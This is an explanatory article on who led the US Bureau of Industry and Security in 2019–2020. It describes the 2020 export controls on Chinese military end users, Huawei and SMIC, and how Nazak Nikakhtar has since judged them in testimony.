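# Nazak Nikakhtar and the 2020 US export controls on Huawei, SMIC and Chinese military end users

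## Who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2019 and 2020

Nazak Nikakhtar is an American trade lawyer and economist who held senior posts in the US Department of Commerce from 2018 to 2021. For about half of 2019, Nikakhtar did the work of the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. In 2020 it made four major changes to controls on China: a rule on military buyers in April, two rules on the telecoms company Huawei in May and August, and the listing of the chipmaker SMIC in December. Nikakhtar had left the bureau before these changes and signed none of the four rules. Cordell Hull, a lawyer from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, ran BIS from November 2019 until early December 2020.

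### How export licensing works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that determine which exports need a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), the EAR also govern reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The bureau can have authority over American goods anywhere in the world, and over some goods that foreign companies make with American parts or technology.

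Whether a sale needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. If it needs one, the seller applies to BIS before shipping. BIS can approve the application, deny it, or return it without action. The regulations also set a license review policy, which is the standard officials use to judge an application. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they deny the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it.

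In *Threats to U.S. National Security*, a statement to the Senate intelligence committee, Nikakhtar (2022) stressed that export controls only subject exports to review and are not bans as such. That is legally correct, but a presumption of denial can come close to a ban in practice. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on military buyers in April 2020, it disclosed that it had been receiving only two or three applications a year under the existing controls on military sales to China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), BIS attributed the low number to the likelihood of refusal.

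The Entity List is the bureau's list of foreign companies, institutions and people that exporters need a license to send specified items to. To add a name, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. That wording comes from the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Entry* (2020), the rule that listed SMIC. Each entry has its own license review policy, so companies on the list can face quite different treatment.

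An interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, decides these listings, so on paper no listing is the work of the head of BIS alone. Commerce chairs the committee, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee adds an entry by majority vote and removes or changes one by unanimous vote. A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to two higher interagency boards and then to the President, under procedures in a December 2020 rule on GovInfo, the government's document archive.

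### Nikakhtar's months at the bureau

Nikakhtar started out at BIS as an industry analyst in the early 2000s and returned to government from private practice in 2018. The Senate confirmed her as Assistant Secretary for Industry and Analysis on 19 March 2018, according to FreightWaves' *BIS pockmarked by vacancies*. That job is in the International Trade Administration, a Commerce Department agency separate from BIS, and mostly involves dealing with American industry and researching its position in world trade.

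The top post at BIS fell vacant the following month, when Mira Ricardel left. The administration eventually gave the work to Nikakhtar, with little publicity, and she also remained assistant secretary. ExecutiveGov's *Nazak Nikakhtar Steps Down From Role as Acting Undersecretary of Industry, Security* dates the start to February 2019. The bureau was short of other leaders too. FreightWaves found that it had no chief counsel, that its deputy under secretary was acting, and that a stand-in headed export enforcement.

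Nikakhtar was officially "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of the Under Secretary. Some powers of a Senate-confirmed post belong only to the person who holds it, while others can be delegated. Nikakhtar had the delegable ones, without Senate confirmation to the post. In practice that meant running the bureau, and the trade press tended to write "acting under secretary", while the government used the longer form. In the Federal Register, the official journal of US regulations, the document printed just before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019) ends with Nikakhtar's signature of 15 August 2019, followed by the title of assistant secretary and the "non-exclusive duties" formula. The heading of *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, a speech Ross gave at the bureau's annual conference,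 describes Nikakhtar the same way.

The most consequential event of these months came on 16 May 2019, when BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) explained the listing by citing an indictment that alleged Huawei and its affiliates had broken US law and used deception and obstruction to avoid detection. Sellers now needed a license to supply Huawei with anything subject to the EAR, and their applications faced a presumption of denial. On 19 August, BIS added 46 more affiliates, bringing the number of listed affiliates to 114.

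President Trump then made the policy less clear. At a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in June, he promised to allow some sales to Huawei. In July Ross told the BIS conference that the bureau would issue licenses where there was no threat to national security, as FreightWaves' *No clear answer for what's next with Huawei export controls* reported. Companies applied for licenses as a result. By the end of August they had filed more than 130 applications and received no responses, according to Reuters' *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (2019).

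Trump had nominated Nikakhtar in April to hold the Under Secretary's post outright. At a Senate banking committee hearing in June, two senators said they could not advance the nomination until they had seen a report, to which Nikakhtar had contributed, that found car imports threatened national security. The firearms industry was waiting for rules that would move its exports under the bureau's jurisdiction. In July, the trade newsletter WTTL (2019) reported that members of the industry said they would oppose Nikakhtar if a vote came before the final rules.

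On 29 August 2019 Nikakhtar gave up the acting duties and returned full time to the job of assistant secretary. Neither Nikakhtar nor the department gave a reason. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that internal divisions at the bureau may have made it hard for Nikakhtar, whom Reuters described as a China hawk, to set policy. Reuters also heard that Nikakhtar's emphasis on national security had often caused friction with industry, though another source praised Nikakhtar's willingness to meet companies. The sources were anonymous, and the first did not say the divisions were why Nikakhtar gave up the acting role.

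Nikakhtar had not withdrawn from the confirmation process at that point. The Senate did not confirm her, but neither the Reuters report nor the later official biographies record whether the White House withdrew the nomination or the Senate let it lapse. Hull, who led the bureau next, also did so only in an acting capacity. When Nikakhtar testified in 2022, the Under Secretary's title had an asterisk and a note about performing its duties.

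### Hull's year in charge

Hull took over in November 2019. It is unclear from the same accounts who did the Under Secretary's work in September and October. Hull had previously been a deputy general counsel at Commerce and, before that, general counsel of the House intelligence committee. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Cordell A. Hull* describes the job as overseeing export control policy, licensing and enforcement.

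The first three of the four 2020 actions fall in this period. Export Compliance Daily's *Head of BIS to Leave Next Month* counted the new Huawei restrictions and the stricter checks on military-related exports among the bureau's most notable moves under Hull. It also mentioned complaints from industry, experts and lawmakers that BIS was moving too slowly on emerging technologies. Freifeld (2020) explained for Reuters that the Huawei rules responded to a gap in the 2019 listing, which had left key foreign supply chains beyond the reach of US authorities. On this account, the 2020 rules grew out of the listing made in Nikakhtar's time, but Hull's bureau decided how to address the listing's limits.

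### Who signed the 2020 rules

Every rule in the Federal Register ends with an official's name. The signatures in the table below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security for April and December, the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) for May, and the Federal Register (2020) for August.

| Action in 2020 | Published | Signed by | Head of BIS at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
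| Military end-user rule | 28 April | Matthew Borman | Cordell Hull (acting) |
| First Huawei rule | 19 May | Wilbur Ross | Cordell Hull (acting) |
| Second Huawei rule | 20 August | Matthew Borman | Cordell Hull (acting) |
| SMIC listing | 22 December, in force from 18 December | Matthew Borman | Unclear |

Borman was a career official, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. Much of the bureau's formal paperwork went out under that title, including replies to listed companies' requests for removal, so Borman's signature reveals little about who wanted a rule or who shaped it. Hull was running the bureau for at least three of the four rules, yet Hull's name is on none of them. Likewise, the lack of Nikakhtar's signature would prove little by itself, and the dates of service are stronger evidence. Ross's signature on the May rule is more informative than Borman's on the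 others because it shows that the Secretary personally approved the first extension of the Huawei controls.

Richard Ashooh, the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, ranked between Hull and Borman. He resigned on 16 July 2020, and the post stayed vacant until late 2021, according to Crowell & Moring's *Presidential Nominees Join the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022). Ashooh had a reputation as a moderating voice on China. The second Huawei rule came out a month after he resigned, but nothing in the public record connects the two.

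In November, after Trump had lost the election, Corey Stewart joined the Commerce Department. Stewart was a trade lawyer and vocal Trump supporter who had lost a Senate race in Virginia two years before. *Trump supporter hired for Commerce Department post, to push hardline China policies* (Freifeld, 2020) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House personnel office had placed him in a newly created post directly above Borman. The sources expected him to help push through tougher China policies before the administration ended on 20 January. William Reinsch, a former Commerce under secretary, called the hiring "peculiar" because the position had not existed before. The SMIC listing about a month later fits what the sources expected, but the listing rule attributes the decision to the interagency committee and does not mention Stewart.

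Hull's last day was to be 4 December 2020, two weeks before the SMIC listing took effect, and it is unclear who headed BIS in between. A leadership page that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) had online on 18 December, the day of the listing, still named Hull as Acting Under Secretary and Jeremy Pelter as acting deputy, so Hull may have stayed on. But the page looks out of date or half revised, because it lists two different people as head of export enforcement and leaves out Stewart. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Cordell A. Hull*, a biography from a body that advises Congress, gives the end of his tenure only as "December 2020". Pelter seems the most likely successor. The commission's *Jeremy Pelter* (2021) confirms that he was acting Under Secretary by August 2021, but that does not show who held the post eight months earlier. By her own account, Nikakhtar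 served in the role only in 2019.

### Nikakhtar's work in 2020

Nikakhtar was still at Commerce throughout 2020 and could in principle have influenced the rules from the assistant secretary's office. The best guide to the job that year is *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar, Senior Commerce Department Official, Joins Wiley* (2021), an announcement from the law firm Nikakhtar joined on leaving government. It describes the 2020 work as leading the government's national security supply chain strategy, which meant assessing with other agencies where the US depended on vulnerable suppliers. It also says, without giving years, that Nikakhtar represented Commerce on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the interagency panel that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The announcement mentions export controls only under 2019. A law firm announcing a new partner would have good reason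 to mention a role in the Huawei and SMIC actions, so the omission is some evidence that Nikakhtar didn't have one.

Some of the thinking behind the April 2020 rules probably dates from Nikakhtar's months running BIS. By July 2019, while she was in charge, the administration had announced a plan to abolish License Exception CIV, which let exporters ship certain controlled items to civilian users without a license. Akin Gump warned clients about the plan at the time in *Commerce Announces Plan to Eliminate License Exception CIV* (2019). BIS carried it out in April 2020, on the same day that it published the companion military end-user rule. The announcement does not show who proposed the plan, though, and the rule ending the exception was not one of the four at issue.

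The earliest evidence of work on those four dates from after Nikakhtar left BIS. Gillis, in *US tightens export controls for China, Russia and Venezuela*, wrote that the military end-user rule was initiated in November 2019, more than two months after Nikakhtar's departure. According to FreightWaves' *US exporters attempt to head off new content restrictions*, trade associations were writing to Ross around December to try to prevent changes to the rule on foreign-made products, which BIS would use against Huawei in 2020. Officials may well have discussed both ideas earlier in private. Still, neither the rule texts nor the press reports on them describe Nikakhtar as taking part in the drafting or the decisions, and there is no good evidence that Nikakhtar used their other post to influence the 2020 rules.

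Nikakhtar performed the duties of the under secretary at BIS in 2019, according to both the Wiley announcement and Nikakhtar's own testimony. Some later biographies are less clear about the date. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar* lists Nikakhtar as assistant secretary "From 2018 to 2021", then adds, without a year, that Nikakhtar "also fulfilled the duties of the under secretary" at BIS. A reader could easily but wrongly conclude that Nikakhtar issued the bureau's big China rules in 2020.

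## What the four 2020 actions changed

Each of the four actions either brought more sales under the license requirement or made licenses harder to get. The April rule covered buyers with military ties in three countries, while the May and August rules dealt only with Huawei. The December rule put SMIC on the Entity List, but on easier terms than BIS gave most of the companies it listed that day.

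### April: military end users

Since 2007, exporters had needed a license to send certain items to China if they knew the items were for a "military end use". In 2014 BIS extended this control to Russia and Venezuela, where exporters also needed a license to sell to a "military end user", even if the buyer wanted the item for civilian purposes. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces the Elimination of License Exception CIV* (2020), the Bush administration had deliberately left Chinese military end users out in 2007, because it was hard to tell whether a Chinese company was supporting military end uses.

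The April 2020 rule ended this lighter treatment of China. Under the EAR, military end users include the armed forces, the national police and government intelligence organizations, as well as any person or organization whose "actions or functions" are meant to support military end uses. This can include ordinary companies. Suppose a Chinese electronics company makes home appliances and also repairs naval radios. Before the rule took effect on 29 June, this control did not require an American supplier to get a license to sell the company chips for its appliances. Afterwards the supplier would probably need one, whatever the chips were for. It was unclear how much military work made a company a military end user. Akin Gump treated it as an open question whether dealings with the Chinese military that were unrelated to the American item would be enough.

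BIS also widened the definition of military end use. The old definition covered building an item into military equipment, and the "use", "development" or "production" of such equipment. WilmerHale's *New Commerce Department Rules Restrict US Exports to China and Other Countries* (2020) pointed out that "use" meant operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing all together, so an instrument that only helped to repair tanks did not qualify. Under the new definition, any one of the six is enough, and an item qualifies even if it only "supports or contributes to" one of them. BIS did not change the definition of a military end user, but that definition refers to military end uses, so more companies fell under it too.

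The rule also added 17 classes of items to the list and broadened three others, in fields such as electronics, telecommunications, information security and lasers. Many were common products that had faced few controls until then. Akin Gump judged that the list now affected virtually every part of the semiconductor industry, and warned that including low-level encryption products could disrupt supply chains for consumer goods.

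The license review policy changed from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. This probably mattered less than the wider scope, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already said that very few applications were filed under the old control because they were likely to be refused. The rule was officially meant to give the government more visibility into these sales and more power to block them or attach conditions. BIS cited the 2017 National Security Strategy and, for China, "widespread civil-military integration". For the same purpose, it required exporters to file electronic records for almost all shipments of controlled items to the three countries. Many shipments worth less than $2,500 had previously been exempt.

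Exporters had to work out for themselves which Chinese companies were military end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received more than 80 requests for guidance, some about 34 specific organizations, and several hundred license applications after the rule took effect. On 23 December it published a list of 102 military end users, 57 in China and 45 in Russia. BIS's *Addition of ‘Military End User’ (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) did not change the scope of the April rule, because the organizations it named were already subject to the license requirement. The list was not exhaustive, so a supplier whose customer was not on it still had to check whether the customer met the definition.

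### May: chips that Huawei designed

The 2019 listing of Huawei applied only to items subject to the EAR. The EAR cover only some foreign-made goods, including those that contain more than a set share of controlled American content and those that meet the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

Before May 2020 the foreign direct product rule was narrow. *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, a client alert from Wiley, the law firm Nikakhtar later joined, explained that the rule applied only if both the American input and the finished foreign product were under national security controls. The alert described the goods under those controls as a relatively small, sensitive set. An ordinary phone chip from a Taiwanese factory would usually fall outside the rule, so the factory could go on supplying Huawei after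 the listing.

In May, BIS created a special version of the rule for Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. It did this by adding a footnote to the Entity List, and the companies it applied to became known as footnote 1 entities. The rule text on GovInfo contains two tests:

- **The software test** covered foreign-made items that Huawei itself produced or developed and that were the direct product of specified American technology or software. The bureau's example was a chip design that Huawei created with electronic design automation software, the programs engineers use to lay out chips.
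- **The equipment test** covered items from a foreign factory if the factory, or a major component of it, was itself the direct product of specified American technology or software. The item also had to be the direct product of technology or software that Huawei had produced or developed. In practice this meant a chip made to Huawei's design.

In either case the seller needed a license only if it knew the item was destined for a footnote 1 entity. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not avoid the rule by not asking where an item was going. The specified technology and software came from 16 classes in electronics, computing and telecommunications, some of them too lightly controlled to trigger the older rule.

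License applications faced a presumption of denial. To spare foreign factories a sudden loss, BIS let them deliver chips already in production by 15 May if they shipped them within 120 days. The official reason, given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, was that Huawei was designing chips with American software and having them made with American equipment at overseas foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

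### August: chips that anyone designed

The May rule left Huawei free to buy chips that other companies had designed. Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020) described the August rule as reportedly an attempt to stop this workaround. Under the August rule, the software test no longer required Huawei to have produced or developed the item. BIS also removed the equipment test's condition about Huawei's technology or software, and that test now applied to an item "no matter from whose design".

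Instead, the seller needed a license if it knew that the item would go into, or be used to develop or produce, a part, component or piece of equipment that Huawei produced, purchased or ordered. It also needed one if Huawei was a party to the transaction, for example as the purchaser or end user. Selling the chip to an independent assembler building phones for Huawei therefore did not remove the license requirement.

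BIS had practical reasons for the change too. Companies had complained that they could not trace the origin of a design through long supply chains, and that several firms often contribute to one chip. The new wording removed the need to trace a design's origin, but it also brought far more chips under control. BIS also wanted foreign chips to face the same restrictions as comparable American ones, so that American sellers would not lose the business to foreign competitors. One industry association asked for an exemption for older technology, such as some radio chips made at 28 nanometers or larger. BIS refused, explaining that the government had considered a technology cut-off before the May rule and had decided that it needed to review every transaction.

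It did, however, relax the review policy for less advanced telecoms products. A note in the Federal Register made the sophistication and capabilities of an item's technology a factor in reviewing applications. The note provided for case-by-case review of foreign-produced items under footnote 1 if they could help a company develop or produce telecoms products "at only below the 5G level (e.g., 4G, 3G, etc.)". All other applications remained under a presumption of denial.

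4G products still need a license under the note, and BIS may refuse one. Because the note uses the word "only", a memory chip that works equally well in 4G and 5G phones would not qualify on a literal reading. The note also covers chips that Huawei designs itself, so a 4G-only Huawei design that had faced a presumption of denial under the May rule could now get case-by-case review.

The August rule also added 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 countries and territories to the Entity List, most of them cloud computing businesses, bringing the number listed to 152. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) justified the additions by the risk that Huawei would use these affiliates to evade the earlier restrictions.

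It also ended the temporary general license. BIS had introduced the license in May 2019, just after it listed Huawei, to give customers time to find other suppliers. It allowed companies to keep existing networks running, support phones already in use and share information on security flaws. Ending it mattered in rural America, where a trade group estimated that up to a quarter of wireless carriers had Huawei equipment. All 13 companies and trade associations that commented wanted to keep the license, while the 12 individual or anonymous commenters were highly critical of Huawei, the Chinese government or the license itself. BIS let the license expire and made only the permission to share security information permanent, so exporters could still tell Huawei about vulnerabilities in its products where this helped protect networks already in operation.

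### One foundry, two chips

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes two chips for Huawei phones on machines that are the direct product of the specified American technology. Huawei designed one of them, and the other is a standard chip that a non-American company designed and sells to many phone makers. Neither contains enough controlled American content to be subject to the EAR on that ground, and neither falls under the older foreign direct product rule.

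Before May 2020 the foundry could supply both chips without an American license. The May rule's equipment test covered one of them, because Huawei had designed it, the machines that made it were the product of American technology, and the foundry knew that Huawei would receive it. The foundry now needed a license to supply that chip and could expect a refusal. If Huawei had used American software to design the chip, the software test also covered the design itself.

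The May rule did not cover the standard chip. Huawei had not produced or developed the chip, so it did not meet the software test, and it was not the product of Huawei's technology, so it did not meet the equipment test either. The foundry could keep making the chip for Huawei, even with the same American-derived machines.

From 17 August, when the new rule took effect, both chips needed a license because they were made on those machines and were going into Huawei phones. Officials would review the application for the standard chip under a presumption of denial if the chip could support 5G phones, and case by case if it could support only 4G or older phones. The foundry could avoid the rule only if it made the chip without the specified American technology or software, and without essential equipment derived from them.

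### The dispute over reach beyond US borders

In this example, the seller is Taiwanese, the buyer is Chinese and the chip never enters the United States. The legal objection to the Huawei rules is that the American government has no authority over such a sale. States usually regulate activity on their own territory and the conduct of their own citizens and companies. The sale's only American connection is the technology behind the foundry's tools.

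The required connection to American technology can be slight. A machine built in another country counts if it is the direct product of the specified American technology, and the whole factory does not have to depend on such machines. When a commenter asked what made equipment "essential" to production, BIS answered that any equipment in the specified classes qualified if it had a role in any stage, including inspection and testing.

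Akin Gump noted that the United States was already the only member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, to claim authority over controlled items once they were in another country. The firm was writing about reexports, which often involve goods that started out in the United States. The Huawei rules went further because they could cover a chip that no American company had made or handled.

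The government answered that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gave BIS the authority it needed under American law. More broadly, it argued that Huawei was evading the 2019 listing. In *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, Ross accused Huawei of working "through third parties to harness U.S. technology" against American interests.

The charge of evasion explains well why the government acted, but it does not settle whether the United States had the right under international law to regulate foreign companies. The foundries' sales were generally lawful under the 2019 listing, and BIS wrote in August that Huawei may have been buying items "not subject to the EAR", so Huawei was using a gap in the rules. The practical case for the rules is stronger. If the controls had bound only American sellers, foreign competitors using American technology could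 have taken over their sales, and Huawei would still have had its chips.

The argument has continued over later chip controls. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) argued that America's extraterritorial controls had been effective and that the government should expand them. Key allies were then exempt from the controls on chipmaking equipment, and McGuire wanted to suspend the exemptions until those allies matched the American restrictions. Effectiveness is a separate question from legality, and the exemptions suggest that even a government confident of its authority may hesitate to use it against its allies.

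### December: SMIC and 76 others

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest chipmaker. It was not on the Entity List for most of 2020, and BIS did not at first apply the April rule to it. The Commerce Department told suppliers who asked for military end-user licenses to sell to SMIC that they did not need them, according to three unnamed people cited in a news report on TechCentral. But in September the department wrote to suppliers that there was an "unacceptable risk" of military use and that certain equipment now required individual licenses. SMIC responded that it had no ties to the Chinese military.

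The December rule went further and required a license for everything subject to the EAR. It added 77 companies, institutions and people to the Entity List, including SMIC and ten related companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) based SMIC's listing on China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which aims to integrate civilian industry with the armed forces, and on evidence of dealings between the company and "entities of concern" in China's military industry. The rule did not publish the evidence. The other additions included the drone maker DJI, which BIS accused of enabling human rights abuses, and shipbuilding research institutes and universities that it linked to Chinese military programs.

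The license review policy for SMIC was unusually mild. For 60 of the 77 additions, BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for all items. For SMIC and its ten related companies, that presumption covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, including extreme ultraviolet technology, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. The figure in nanometers refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. BIS reviewed applications for all other items case by case. It also did not make SMIC a footnote 1 entity, so the special foreign direct product rule for Huawei did not apply to SMIC.

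The word "uniquely" narrowed the presumption of denial, because chipmakers use many of the same tools for several generations of chips. The industry consultant Handel Jones observed that some tools for 14-nanometer chips can also make 7-nanometer ones, Taiwan News reported. Such a tool could help SMIC make chips well below the 10-nanometer line, but because it also serves older chips, it is not uniquely required for advanced ones, at least on the ordinary meaning of the words. An American company would still need a license to sell it to SMIC, but officials would review the application case by case. An application to sell SMIC an extreme ultraviolet machine would face a presumption of denial.

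Officials did not stick to that reading. Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021) reported that a BIS official had endorsed case-by-case review for tools that also serve older chips, but on another occasion had interpreted "uniquely required" to include tools that can reach 10 nanometers but also work for larger sizes. Under the second interpretation, the tool in the example would face a presumption of denial. Orrick added that other government departments could interpret the standard for themselves, so a company planning a sale could not tell from the text alone which policy would apply.

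Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio, both Republicans, thought the ordinary reading made the listing close to useless. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 21 December, they warned that the rule would let nearly all sales to SMIC continue (McCaul and Rubio 2020). They wanted BIS to raise the threshold to 16 nanometers and replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing". Their wording would have put the tool in the example under a presumption of denial regardless of its other uses. "Nearly all" probably exaggerated what the rule guaranteed, since officials could still refuse a sale under case-by-case review. But the lawmakers were right that the text gave officials little direction to do so.

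The wording outlasted the Trump administration. In March 2022 the two lawmakers repeated and expanded their request, calling for a policy of denial for anything capable of producing chips at 16 nanometers and a presumption of denial for all other items, including the older deep ultraviolet machines (Rubio and McCaul 2022). BIS moved several SMIC companies to a presumption of denial near the end of the Biden administration, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

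## How Nikakhtar has described and judged the controls

Since leaving government, Nikakhtar has argued in testimony that export controls on China should cover far more than they do. She has said much less about the four actions of 2020, mostly in short passages and footnotes. She has cited the special foreign direct product rule for Huawei as a model and called the license terms for Huawei and SMIC too lenient. She has said more about the 2019 Huawei listing, which BIS made while she was running the bureau.

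### Testimony as a serving official

Nikakhtar, then assistant secretary, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 July 2020, ten weeks after BIS published the first Huawei rule and less than three weeks before the second took effect. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The China Challenge* (2023), the record of the hearing, she focused mainly on Chinese subsidies, underpriced exports and American dependence on China for goods such as rare earths. She brought up Huawei's plan for an optical fiber research center in Britain and reports that Beijing might retaliate against Nokia and Ericsson if Europe banned Huawei, but she did not mention the new export rules.

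Her testimony reveals little about what she thought of the controls. BIS handled export controls, and officials testifying for a department usually keep to their own areas of responsibility. When Senator Dan Sullivan asked what the government should do about companies that hand over technology to get into the Chinese market, Nikakhtar proposed financial help for companies that leave China and louder warnings about the risks of operating there.

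One passage of her testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee bears on her later argument. She said that America's most advanced industries earned substantial revenue from exports to China, and that this gave Beijing control over their ability to pay for research. She called it "an extraordinary vulnerability".

### Credit for the 2019 listing

By 2022 Nikakhtar was a partner at Wiley and chaired its national security practice, but she testified in a personal capacity. On 14 April she told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the United States did not need to wait for its allies before restricting exports (Nikakhtar 2022, *Challenging China's Trade Practices*). She repeated the argument almost word for word to the Senate intelligence committee in May and added proposals to control university research and exports of data.

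Huawei was her main example. When BIS listed the company in May 2019, American businesses protested that foreign competitors would take over their sales. Nikakhtar said that allied countries instead began to cut back their own sales to Huawei, mostly in private and under no legal obligation, because the American action gave them "top cover". The result, she said, was "the crushing defeat of Huawei's smartphone business". She named no country or company that had cut back, and she did not claim credit for the listing.

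The timing does not fit this account well. In 2020, BIS closed the gap in the 2019 listing with two Huawei rules, which put many foreign chipmakers under a legal obligation. Nikakhtar's evidence of Huawei's defeat was a news report from August 2021, a year after the second rule. She did not mention that BIS had extended the controls since the 2019 listing, so she credited the listing with an effect that was probably due at least partly to the 2020 rules. Her wider point may still hold, because those rules were also unilateral, but they worked by compelling foreign companies rather than by setting an example for allied governments.

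### Why she wants wider controls

Nikakhtar describes the traditional strategy of export control officials as "run faster". Under this strategy, American companies are meant to stay ahead by selling advanced technology to China and spending the revenue on the next generation. She thinks this has failed, and wants the government to "block" transfers as well as invest in innovation at home.

Nikakhtar's main objection is that the Chinese buyer gains more than the American seller. A company may need decades to develop a technology, and its customer then gets it almost overnight, without the trial and error. In 2022 she gave the example of the Dutch company ASML, which took 20 years to develop its extreme ultraviolet machines. She predicted that Chinese industry could reverse-engineer one in three years, but she gave no source for that figure, and China had not acquired such a machine, so the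 example doesn't show what past sales have done. She also cited an American company whose chip technology, she said, had helped the Chinese military develop hypersonic weapons. This example is more relevant because it describes something she said had already happened, but she did not name the company or explain how much its technology contributed.

The following year Nikakhtar (2023), in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, told a House subcommittee that China's industrial subsidies far exceed what any American company could earn there, so export revenue cannot secure a lasting lead. She cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's finding that China was ahead in 37 of 44 key technologies. The institute ranks countries by high-impact research papers, which are at best a rough guide to who makes better chips or weapons. The ranking also does not show that American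 exports put China ahead.

Even if China gains more from a sale, an American company that loses its Chinese customers has less to spend on research. Nikakhtar argues that companies can replace those customers at home and in allied countries. She also doubts that strict controls would drive companies abroad, because no other country matches the United States for legal protection, infrastructure and stability. Her argument about replacing customers is hard to reconcile with her 2020 warning. If Chinese revenue pays for so much American research, cutting it off would do real damage unless companies found new customers just as quickly. She conceded in 2023 that alternative supply chains would take time to develop, and she did not estimate how much of the lost revenue companies could replace.

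Nikakhtar then argues that narrow controls do not work. Chinese companies can get a restricted product through an intermediary that the rules do not cover, and American inspectors have little chance of catching them. The inspectors need Beijing's permission to visit a buyer, may wait weeks for it and then get only a few hours on site. She also objected that the chip controls of October 2022 restricted equipment for only the most advanced chips, although most chipmaking equipment can produce several generations of chips with minor adjustments. McCaul and Rubio had made much the same objection to the SMIC listing. She pointed out, too, that a sensitive chip can go to China without a license inside a gaming computer if the computer is not controlled and the buyer is not restricted. This part of her case is fairly solid, since anyone can check most of these gaps against the text of the rules.

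She blames the gaps largely on lobbying. She says agencies write "nuanced" rules that appear to protect national security but leave room for substantial business with China. She discussed the subject again in a 2024 interview on Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaTalk. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech*, Nikakhtar said that career officials at Commerce found it hard to switch from promoting exports to restricting them. She added that agencies should listen to industry but independently check what it tells them.

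In her 2023 testimony, Nikakhtar said that licensing officers had sometimes returned applications without action to avoid a dispute between departments, leaving exporters to decide for themselves whether to ship. She did not say how many times this had happened. She also wanted to reduce BIS's power in such disputes by giving each department one equal vote and having the National Security Council break ties.

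The 2020 rules only partly support the lobbying argument. In August BIS relaxed its review policy for some telecoms products, but it went against industry's wishes on older chip technology and the temporary general license.

Nikakhtar therefore concludes that controls have to be broad. She would apply a presumption of denial to every company on the Entity List, and to sensitive technology for any buyer in China. She would list every Chinese company that supports the military, even indirectly. Foreign-made products generally need a license for China if more than 25 percent of their content is controlled American content, and she would lower that threshold. She would also have BIS license no sensitive controlled items for China until Beijing allows full inspections, which would be a ban on a large class of goods, though perhaps a temporary one.

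### The Honor example

Honor was Huawei's cheaper phone brand until November 2020, when Huawei sold it to a group of Chinese buyers. Huawei said it kept no shares. BIS did not put the separate company on the Entity List, so American suppliers could sell to it. Nikakhtar told the House subcommittee that this "defies logic", because Honor was helping Huawei get American exports despite Huawei's listing.

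Nikakhtar wanted BIS to borrow the tests for control and affiliation that another part of the Commerce Department uses in cases about unfairly priced imports. A 25 percent stake would count as control and a 5 percent stake as affiliation. Companies could also be affiliated without any ownership, through shared directors or managers, family ties, or a close supplier-customer relationship. BIS would name as many affiliates as it could find through ownership. A general regulation would cover the others, and exporters would have to investigate their customers.

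Nikakhtar said that this approach would let BIS list Honor immediately. But if Huawei really kept no shares in Honor, a test of Huawei's ownership would not cover it, and the case for listing it would depend on business and personal ties. Such ties may well exist. Nikakhtar referred to "substantial information" about Honor's conduct, but the only source she cited for it was a 2021 *Wired* article that questioned how independent of Huawei the company was. She did not describe any particular shipment that Honor had passed on. She also complained that BIS had not listed Honor four years after it listed Huawei, but Honor had been a separate company for only two and a half of those years.

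The sale illustrates a weakness in the Entity List, since a business can escape it by changing owners. But her testimony does not establish whether Honor was supplying Huawei.

### Her judgments on the 2020 rules

Nikakhtar's clearest praise for any of the four actions came in 2023, in a passage on how to widen the foreign direct product rule. She thought the ordinary rule was too limited and wanted a much wider version for all of China, "somewhat analogous" to the one for Huawei. Her version would cover many more buyers than the Huawei rule but fewer goods for each buyer, because it would apply only to products that the United States would control if they were made domestically. The Huawei rule had no such condition. She did not address the legal objection to regulating sales between foreign companies.

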